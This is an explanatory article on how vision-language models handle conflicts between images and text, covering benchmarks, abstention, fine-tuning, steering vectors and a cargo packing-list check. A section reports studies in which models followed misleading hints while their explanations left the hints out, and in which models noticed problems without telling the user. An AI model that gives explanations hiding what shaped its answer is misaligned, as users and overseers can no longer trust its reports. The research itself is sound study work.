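| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.2% | 15.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14.2% | 4.3% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did best, but it may have had an advantage because the same version of o1 had proposed the errors. GPT-4o scored almost 15 points higher with the descriptions, which suggests that part of its difficulty was reading the page. The main results include no human score for comparison, but human experts reviewed 747 edited pages and kept only the 534 whose errors they considered realistic.

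GPT-4o and o1 led the open models most clearly on factual contradictions and misattributed identities, but all six models struggled with numerical discrepancies. Conflicts between two images were the easiest to locate, followed by conflicts between an image and a text. Errors confined to a single part of the page were the hardest. Accuracy also fell sharply as the number of parts grew, so a wrong tier count may be harder to find in a long packing list than in a one-line caption.

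Asking the four open models to reason step by step changed their scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. In a two-stage procedure, the model listed the five most likely locations of the disagreement, the researchers outlined them on the page, and the model checked again. This raised GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points and Qwen's by 4.6, but lowered InternVL's slightly.

Every page in MMIR contains an error, and the models were asked to look for it, so MMIR doesn't measure false alarms or whether a model would report an error unprompted.

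### Telling the user without being asked

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tests whether models point out problems in a request that the user doesn't mention, such as a missing object, an ambiguous reference, a contradiction or an impossible task. Without being asked, the strongest commercial models pointed out less than 40% of these problems, and most open models less than 20%. When asked directly about the problem, OpenAI's o3 was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 65.1%.

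The paper attributes the gap to suppression, meaning that the models often recognise the problem but don't express it. That may be true in many cases, but the comparison can't establish it, because a direct question also directs the model to the problem, and the model may have found it only for that reason. In the cargo case, answering "Do the photograph and the list agree on the number of tiers?" is much easier than noticing the disagreement while answering something else.

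A model that doesn't mention the disagreement may also be doing what the user asked. A user who asks what the photograph shows is asking about one source, and a model that checked every attachment for discrepancies would become tiresome, especially if many of its warnings were false. The user may already know about the discrepancy, as when a clerk is replacing an outdated packing list and needs only the new count.

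This is a good reason not to mention trivial differences, but it only weakly justifies staying silent about a missing tier. A user who attaches a packing list to a photograph of the same load probably intends to rely on the list, and can't ask about a conflict they haven't noticed. The model can answer "four" first, then add one sentence saying that the list differs from the photograph.

A model that doesn't report a disagreement may still have mixed the two sources, contrary to what the objection assumes. Hua and colleagues asked models to report only the picture or only the caption. On every dataset, almost all the models were less accurate when the other source contradicted the one they had to report. If a model answers "five" to a question about the photograph, the number may have come from the list, and without a warning the user can't tell.

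### Declining to answer

Some conflicts leave no good answer, so a model may do best to abstain, that is, to decline to answer. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, measured how often models abstain when the text and image retrieved for them conflict. The benchmark, CMC-Bench, has 3,768 items based on chart questions and university-level exam questions. It distinguishes conflicts about facts, times, entities and levels of detail.

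Each item comes in one of four conditions: both the image and the text support the right answer, only the image does, only the text does, or neither does. Conflicts lowered the accuracy of four open models by 17 to 46 percentage points compared with items where both sources supported the right answer. Models that leaned towards text did especially badly when only the image was right.

The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported on 51.9%. Catapang objects to scores that count both as "hallucination". For example, two models might each answer 50 of 100 conflicts correctly, with one declining to answer the rest and the other inventing a number for each. A combined score would rate them equally, although only the second would put false figures in the user's records.

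Abstention also has a cost, because a model that learns to decline may decline questions it used to answer correctly. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measures this cost by comparing each answer before and after the change. Let L be the share of answerable questions that go from right to wrong, counting an unnecessary refusal as wrong, and let F be the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy on answerable questions is

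ΔAcc = F − L

One method in the study lost 62 right answers but corrected 41 wrong ones. The net loss was only 21 of 5,626 answerable questions (0.4%), which hides most of the 62 losses.

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged and adds a simple classifier that uses the model's first output scores to estimate whether the question can be answered. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang sets the threshold on separate questions so that ReFrain replaces none of the correct answers to them, or at most a chosen share. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B already trained for the task, and about half the test questions were unanswerable.

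| Method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.6% | – | – |
| Veto, no loss allowed when setting the threshold | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, 0.5% loss allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Veto, classifier's default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Added image-text matching signal (CLIP-UP) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

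The best setting depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Compared with no veto, the default threshold leads to correct refusals on another 37.5% of the unanswerable questions but loses right answers on 5.3% of the answerable ones (298 / 5,626). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the default threshold helps only when at least 12% of questions are unanswerable, since gains and losses roughly balance at that share (0.375 × 0.12 ≈ 0.053 × 0.88). A company whose photographs and lists nearly always agree would do better with a stricter limit on lost right answers.

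On a new set of images, the veto with the 0.5% allowance lost no right answers and correctly declined 66.1% of the unanswerable questions. Ordinary training to abstain was about 5 points better at declining them, and it lost four right answers but corrected five wrong ones. ReFrain's advantage is therefore that it rarely loses a right answer, though it isn't always the best at declining.

Zhang's unanswerable questions have no correct option, have options that don't fit the question, or ask about something that doesn't match the image. The last kind comes closest to a modality conflict, but none of the three pairs a photograph with a document that contradicts it. In the cargo case, if the user asked only about the photograph, declining would withhold the correct answer, "four". If the user asked how many cartons arrived, declining could be right.

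A model could use its own confidence to decide when to abstain, but written reasoning can make that confidence less reliable. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) starts with matching inputs in three modalities, including sound, replaces some of them with content about something else, and includes an option to abstain in every question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought most models' decisions to abstain closer to human judgement, but it also made the probabilities they gave their answers more overconfident. A model that abstained only when its probability fell below a fixed threshold could then give more wrong answers.

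### What explanations reveal

Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal a conflict between the picture and the text, because its written reasoning may appear to rest on the image while the answer follows the text. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified a polygon as purple. When the researchers added a text hint in favour of "red", the model answered "red" and explained its answer without mentioning the hint.

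The researchers tested misleading hints on 50 polygon scenes that the model had answered correctly without hints. When the only hints were marks drawn on the picture, the model gave the suggested wrong answer in 44 scenes, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading text hint, the model gave the wrong answer in 49 scenes, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither hint.

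Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text hint, 3 mentioned only the marks, 5 mentioned both and 6 mentioned neither. An explanation that names one influence can therefore leave out another. The omission doesn't show that the model concealed anything, since it may not have detected the marks.

Asking the model to cite its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints did not reliably improve its explanations or its answers. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither hint fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the suggested wrong answer in 39 scenes. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the same request raised the share of suggested wrong answers from 83% to 95%, and the number of these answers that mentioned neither hint rose from at least 46 to 60. Across 12 combinations of model and task, suggested wrong answers that mentioned no hint became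 less common in four and more common in five.

Smaller versions of recent commercial models varied a lot in the same study. With both misleading hints on the polygons, GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested answer in 12 of 34 scenes and mentioned neither hint in 6 of those 12. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it in 15 of 36 and mentioned neither hint in 2 of those 15. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave it in 20 of 42 but always mentioned a hint. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a hint, but it never gave the suggested answer on 48 recoloured photographs. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that some recent commercial models, like old open ones, can be influenced by a hint without reporting it.

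The researchers also tested whether the reasoning itself affects the answer. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints and began Qwen2.5-VL's reply with the reasoning it had written when there were no hints, including its answer. It then chose the right answer 30 times. When they began the reply with only the earlier answer, it was right 38 times. When they kept the reasoning but removed the answer, it was right once. The remaining text was mostly generic remarks, so more informative reasoning might have helped. But in this test the model needed only the earlier answer, so a reader would have been wrong to credit the explanation for the change.

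## Reducing the failures and checking the results

A fix can change the prompt, the model's parameters, its internal state while it answers, or the system around it. Warnings in the prompt had mixed results, and so did transcribing a picture before solving a problem. Switching off the attention heads that copy a number worked well on small open models, and adding a vector to the internal state pushed the models in the CLEVR-CONFLICT experiments towards either the picture or the text. Both methods must be applied again for every answer, whereas training makes a lasting change to the model's parameters.

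### Training on false premises

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared three fixes on their dataset of conflicts, MMMC (Multimodal Modality Conflict). They started from existing questions about photographs and had GPT-4o-mini replace an object, attribute or relationship with one that the photograph doesn't show. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers. It was told which detail was missing but wasn't given the photographs, so it couldn't misread them. After human checks, the dataset had 20,000 questions, including 2,000 for testing.

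The simplest repair was prompting the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce 10,000 reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to 1,000 questions, and another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared them with the reference answers. An answer earned +1 if it had the same meaning as the reference and −1 otherwise, and training made answers that earned +1 more likely.

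The table shows how often the replies wrongly assumed that the missing detail was in the picture, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | No repair | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
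| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

Reinforcement learning did best for every model it was used on, but it was less stable. InstructBLIP, the oldest design here, began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant replies during training. Its results varied widely between runs, and the average quality of its replies fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. InstructBLIP's lower rate isn't clearly an improvement, because an unintelligible reply doesn't describe a missing ball.

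Both kinds of training can also damage other abilities. Qwen2-VL-7B mostly kept its scores on nine ordinary tests, but InstructBLIP lost half its score on one test after supervised fine-tuning and three quarters of its score on two others after reinforcement learning.

Every question in MMMC contains a false assumption, so a program that always replied "The image does not contain that" would score very well. Qwen2-VL-7B probably learned more than this reply, because its scores on ordinary tests held steady. But those tests don't include a document that may be right or wrong, so they don't show whether the trained model would still accept a correct packing list.

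### Training with true text as well

Deng and colleagues included true text in their training data. They fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 examples, divided equally among questions with text only, questions with a picture only, and pictures with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. These are the accuracies on other VQAv2 questions:

| Model | Picture only | Matching text | Corrupted text | Irrelevant text |
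|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

The gains with corrupted text are large, but both models lost about 5 points or more when the text was right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the text is wrong. If q is the share of wrong texts and the rest are right, training changes LLaVA-NeXT's overall accuracy by

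42.6q − 4.8(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only if more than about 10% of the texts are wrong. For Qwen2-VL the threshold is about 15%. If 2% of texts are wrong, training lowers overall accuracy by about 4 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 5 for Qwen2-VL.

Overall accuracy is the wrong target for someone who wants to catch bad packing lists, because a model that repeats a correct list adds nothing. A drop in accuracy still matters, though, because each new error on a correct list can become a false alarm.

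The additive rule shows why giving text less weight is not enough to prevent errors. In the earlier example, cutting the text's weight to 0.6 changed the model's answer from "five" to "four". This corrects the answer if the load has four tiers, but makes a right answer wrong if it has five and a shadow hides the top one.

A better repair would make the model follow true text more often than false text. LLaVA-NeXT learned to do this to some extent. The gap between how often it followed true and false text grew to as much as 40 points, and true text still raised its accuracy by 10 points over the picture alone. For Qwen2-VL, the benefit of true text shrank from 7 points to 3, so its repair consisted largely of using the text less.

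Deng and colleagues found that a model trained without the text-only examples may reject text indiscriminately. The difficulty of the examples also seems to matter. *Beyond Fixed Biases* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on conflicts where one source was much easier to use did not generalise, and that training needed cases in which the model was close to undecided. Training on clear photographs with absurd captions may therefore do little to help a model handle a dim photograph with a plausible list.

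The benefits also carried over unevenly to other material. Averaged over the three kinds of added text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 46% to 72% on brand recognition and from 51% to 56% on documents, but by less than one percentage point on mathematical problems.

### Steering towards one source

It is also possible to shift a model's preference without retraining it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, asked a model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image. They recorded the model's internal state at the last position of each prompt and averaged the differences:

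u = (1/N) Σ (x_text − x_image)

The vector u points from "use the image" to "use the text". The researchers scaled it until it was about as long as a typical internal state, then added it at one layer for every token the model wrote. Subtracting it steers the model towards the image. Much longer vectors produced repetitive and meaningless replies.

The test used 2,000 conflicts between image and text that the models could answer almost perfectly from either source alone. Steering raised the share of answers that followed the image from 15.3% to 48.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.5% to 57.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A plain instruction raised these shares to 32.3% and 52.8%.

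The results for counting were much weaker. On another benchmark, which adds misleading text to questions about pictures, Qwen2-VL's average accuracy rose from 6.0% to 18.4%. Most of that gain came from questions about objects, where accuracy rose from 8.0% to 51.5%, while accuracy on counting fell from 6.0% to 5.0%. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on counting rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, but an instruction alone raised it to 13.5%.

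Steering vectors don't have to come from a model that reads images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues derived them from text-only language models and used them to improve the vision-language models built on those models. But a vector that favours the image does so even when the image is wrong. Someone has to decide in advance which source deserves more trust, and in a check of packing lists that isn't known.

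### Reading the photograph without the list

A check is safer if the model doesn't see the list while it reads the photograph, because the list can't influence the count, however heavily the model relies on text.

Logistics companies compared goods with records long before vision-language models existed. Naumann, Hertlein and colleagues (2023) distinguish documentation from verification in *Literature Review*, a survey of computer vision in transport and warehousing. Documentation only records what a camera sees, while verification also compares it with existing data, such as a database of shipments. One system from 2020 finds a loaded pallet in a photograph, straightens the image of each visible side and counts the packages there, then works out how the whole pallet is packed.

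Shipments also come with papers that state the types and quantities of goods, but Naumann and colleagues knew of no research on reading such documents specifically for logistics. A vision-language model can read both the pallet and the paper, but checking one against the other works better if the model reads them separately.

For the cargo photograph, the procedure could be as follows:

1. The model receives only the photograph and a neutral question, such as "How many tiers of cartons are there, from the floor to the top?" Nothing in the conversation or the file name gives the listed number.
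2. In a separate conversation, the model receives only the list and extracts the number of tiers, the total, the unit and the date, along with the line where each appears.
3. An ordinary program converts the units and compares the numbers.
4. If they differ, the program sends both numbers and both sources to a person, or requests another photograph.

A program can do step 3 without a language model. It gives the same result every time it compares 4 with 5, however confidently the list is worded. It can also check that the list's figures multiply to the stated total. It should compare tiers with tiers where possible, because the photograph may not show the depth of the load.

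True text helps a model interpret a picture, as the table for VQAv2 shows, and a model that reads the picture separately loses that help. The loss is worth accepting for a check, because if the list has influenced the count, agreement between the two is no longer good evidence that the list is right.

### One thousand consignments

To see what separate reading can and can't achieve, suppose again that a company handles 1,000 consignments and 20 of the lists are wrong.

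If a model reads the photograph and the list together and follows the text in 80% of conflicts, it repeats the list's wrong number in 16 of the 20 cases. In the other 4, its answer differs from the list, so someone who compares the two can find the error.

Now suppose the model reads the photograph separately and is right 90% of the time. It counts correctly for 18 of the 20 consignments with wrong lists, so the check flags all 18. It misreads the other 2, but the check usually flags those as well, because the model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the list. The model also misreads 10% of the 980 consignments with correct lists, which adds 98 false alarms. Of about 116 alarms in total, roughly five in six are therefore false.

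This calculation assumes that:

- the photograph shows enough to determine the count;
- the model extracts the number from the list without error;
- the model misreads photographs equally often whether the list is right or wrong;
- the program flags every difference, however small.

A packing list that is usually wrong for untidy loads would violate the third assumption, because untidy loads are also harder to count.

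Five in six alarms are false, but wrong lists are still about eight times as common among the flagged consignments as in a random sample. Checking 116 consignments at random would find only 2 or 3 of them. Whether that improvement is good enough depends on how much work a check takes. Looking at a photograph takes seconds, whereas unloading a container can take hours.

Reading both sources together doesn't solve the problem of false alarms either. Suppose the model goes with the list in 80% of the cases where its own reading differs, regardless of which is right. It then suppresses about 78 of the 98 false alarms, but also the same share of the real ones. About 20 false alarms and 4 real ones remain, so five in six alarms are still false.

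### Better counting, tolerances and refusals

Let a be the share of photographs that the model reads correctly and b the share of lists that are wrong. Counting only the alarms that come from correct readings as real, the share of real alarms is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With b at 2%, the results are:

| Photographs read correctly | Real alarms, at least | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
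|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Half of the alarms are real when a = 1 − b, meaning the model misreads photographs exactly as often as the lists are wrong. A company with fewer errors in its lists therefore needs more accurate counting to reach that share. Even 90% accuracy is optimistic for anything but tiers or a few well-separated objects. At the 21.9% that the best model achieved in UNICBench, the check would flag about 765 of the 980 correct consignments. Counting tiers should be more accurate, since that benchmark includes dense crowds, but none of the counting studies measured it.

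A tolerance can reduce false alarms if the model's mistakes are smaller than the errors on the lists. Suppose the program ignores differences of up to two cartons. This filters out 70 of the 98 misreadings but also 4 of the 20 wrong lists. The check then raises 28 false alarms and still catches at least 14 wrong lists, so about one alarm in three is real.

The effect of a tolerance depends on whether it is set in cartons or tiers. With three columns and two rows, miscounting the tiers by one changes the total by six cartons, so a tolerance of two cartons is too small to cover such mistakes. A tolerance of one tier would cover most of them, but it would also hide the discrepancy in the cargo example.

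The model could also decline to count unclear photographs. Naumann and colleagues describe a barcode reader from 2020 that found and read only 44.6% of the barcodes in 400 difficult images, but gave no wrong codes. A tier counter with the same record would catch about 9 of the 20 wrong lists and raise no false alarms. Such a counter would be hard to build because a stack of cartons has nothing like the check digit that exposes misreadings in many barcodes.

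### When a second reading repeats the error

Another way to remove false alarms is to read each flagged photograph again and keep the alarm only if the second count also differs from the list. If the second reading is also right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 10 of the 98 false alarms and at least 16 of the 18 real ones would remain, so most of the remaining alarms would be real.

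Two readings by the same model are unlikely to be that independent, because they share a visual encoder, training and usually the photograph. If the model mistakes a strip of tape for the edge of a carton once, it will probably do so again. If half of the misreadings recur, 49 false alarms and about 17 real ones remain, so about three in four alarms are still false.

Van Sprang and colleagues' results suggest that such repetition is common. When the format of MMLU questions changed, GPT-5-mini gave the same wrong answer to nearly half of the questions it had got wrong in text. These were exam questions rather than counting tasks, but the results show that agreement between a model's answers can reflect a shared mistake.

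People share errors too. In the contest that Dumery and colleagues held, averaging the 33 participants' guesses reduced the error only from 79% to 60%. If their errors had been unrelated and as often too high as too low, averaging would have reduced it to about 14% (79 / √33). Most of the error must therefore have been common to many participants, so asking more people would have helped little.

A second reading should therefore differ from the first in whatever is likely to cause the error. A photograph from another side can reveal a tier that a shadow hid, or show how deep the load is. A program built only for counting may make different mistakes from a vision-language model. For tightly packed cartons, one can also measure the volume from several views. Dumery and colleagues had an average volume error of about 9%, which would often be precise enough to detect a missing tier in a five-tier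 load, since its absence reduces the volume by 20%.

Independent readings still can't correct an error made before the photograph was taken. If someone photographed the wrong load, every accurate count from the photograph will give the same wrong total for the intended load.

### What a reliability claim should report

A supplier might claim that its model is "95% accurate on shipping documents". A model that copies every list could meet that claim if at least 95% of the lists are right. Using four measures together makes it much harder for a useless system to meet such a claim.

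Accuracy under conflict shows whether the model can still answer correctly when one source is wrong. The test should include both wrong text and misleading pictures, since a model that always follows the picture would otherwise score perfectly. Reports should also give the accuracy on the same questions with matching text. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy with corrupted text from 50.8% to 82.7%, but it lowered accuracy with matching text from 92.8% to 87.0%, which makes the gain less impressive.

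Testing consistency across formats shows whether a model gives the same number for a typed list, a scan and a photograph of that list. In a system that reads the list and counts the cartons separately, misreading "30" as "50" in a scan would raise a false alarm even if the model counted the cartons correctly. The render-equivalence rate is a suitable measure of consistency across formats, but only together with accuracy.

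The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have to be measured with the same settings, because adding a tolerance or using a stricter threshold changes both. The supplier should also state whether the model reported conflicts unprompted or in answer to a direct question about them.

A buyer can't work out from these rates alone what share of alarms will be real, because that also depends on how many lists are wrong. If a system detects 90% of wrong lists and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones, nine in ten of its alarms are real in a test where half the lists are wrong. In the example with 20 wrong lists in 1,000, about one in six is real. A test set with many planted conflicts can therefore make a system look far more useful than it will be in a warehouse.

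Planted conflicts are still necessary because real ones are rare. If a system catches 18 of 20 wrong lists, its true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%. To measure detection more precisely, a company could alter the numbers on a few hundred correct lists. It could then measure false alarms on ordinary consignments that someone has counted by hand. The altered lists should include many that are off by a single tier of cartons, because a system that catches only lists with twice the true number of cartons would miss the error in the cargo example.
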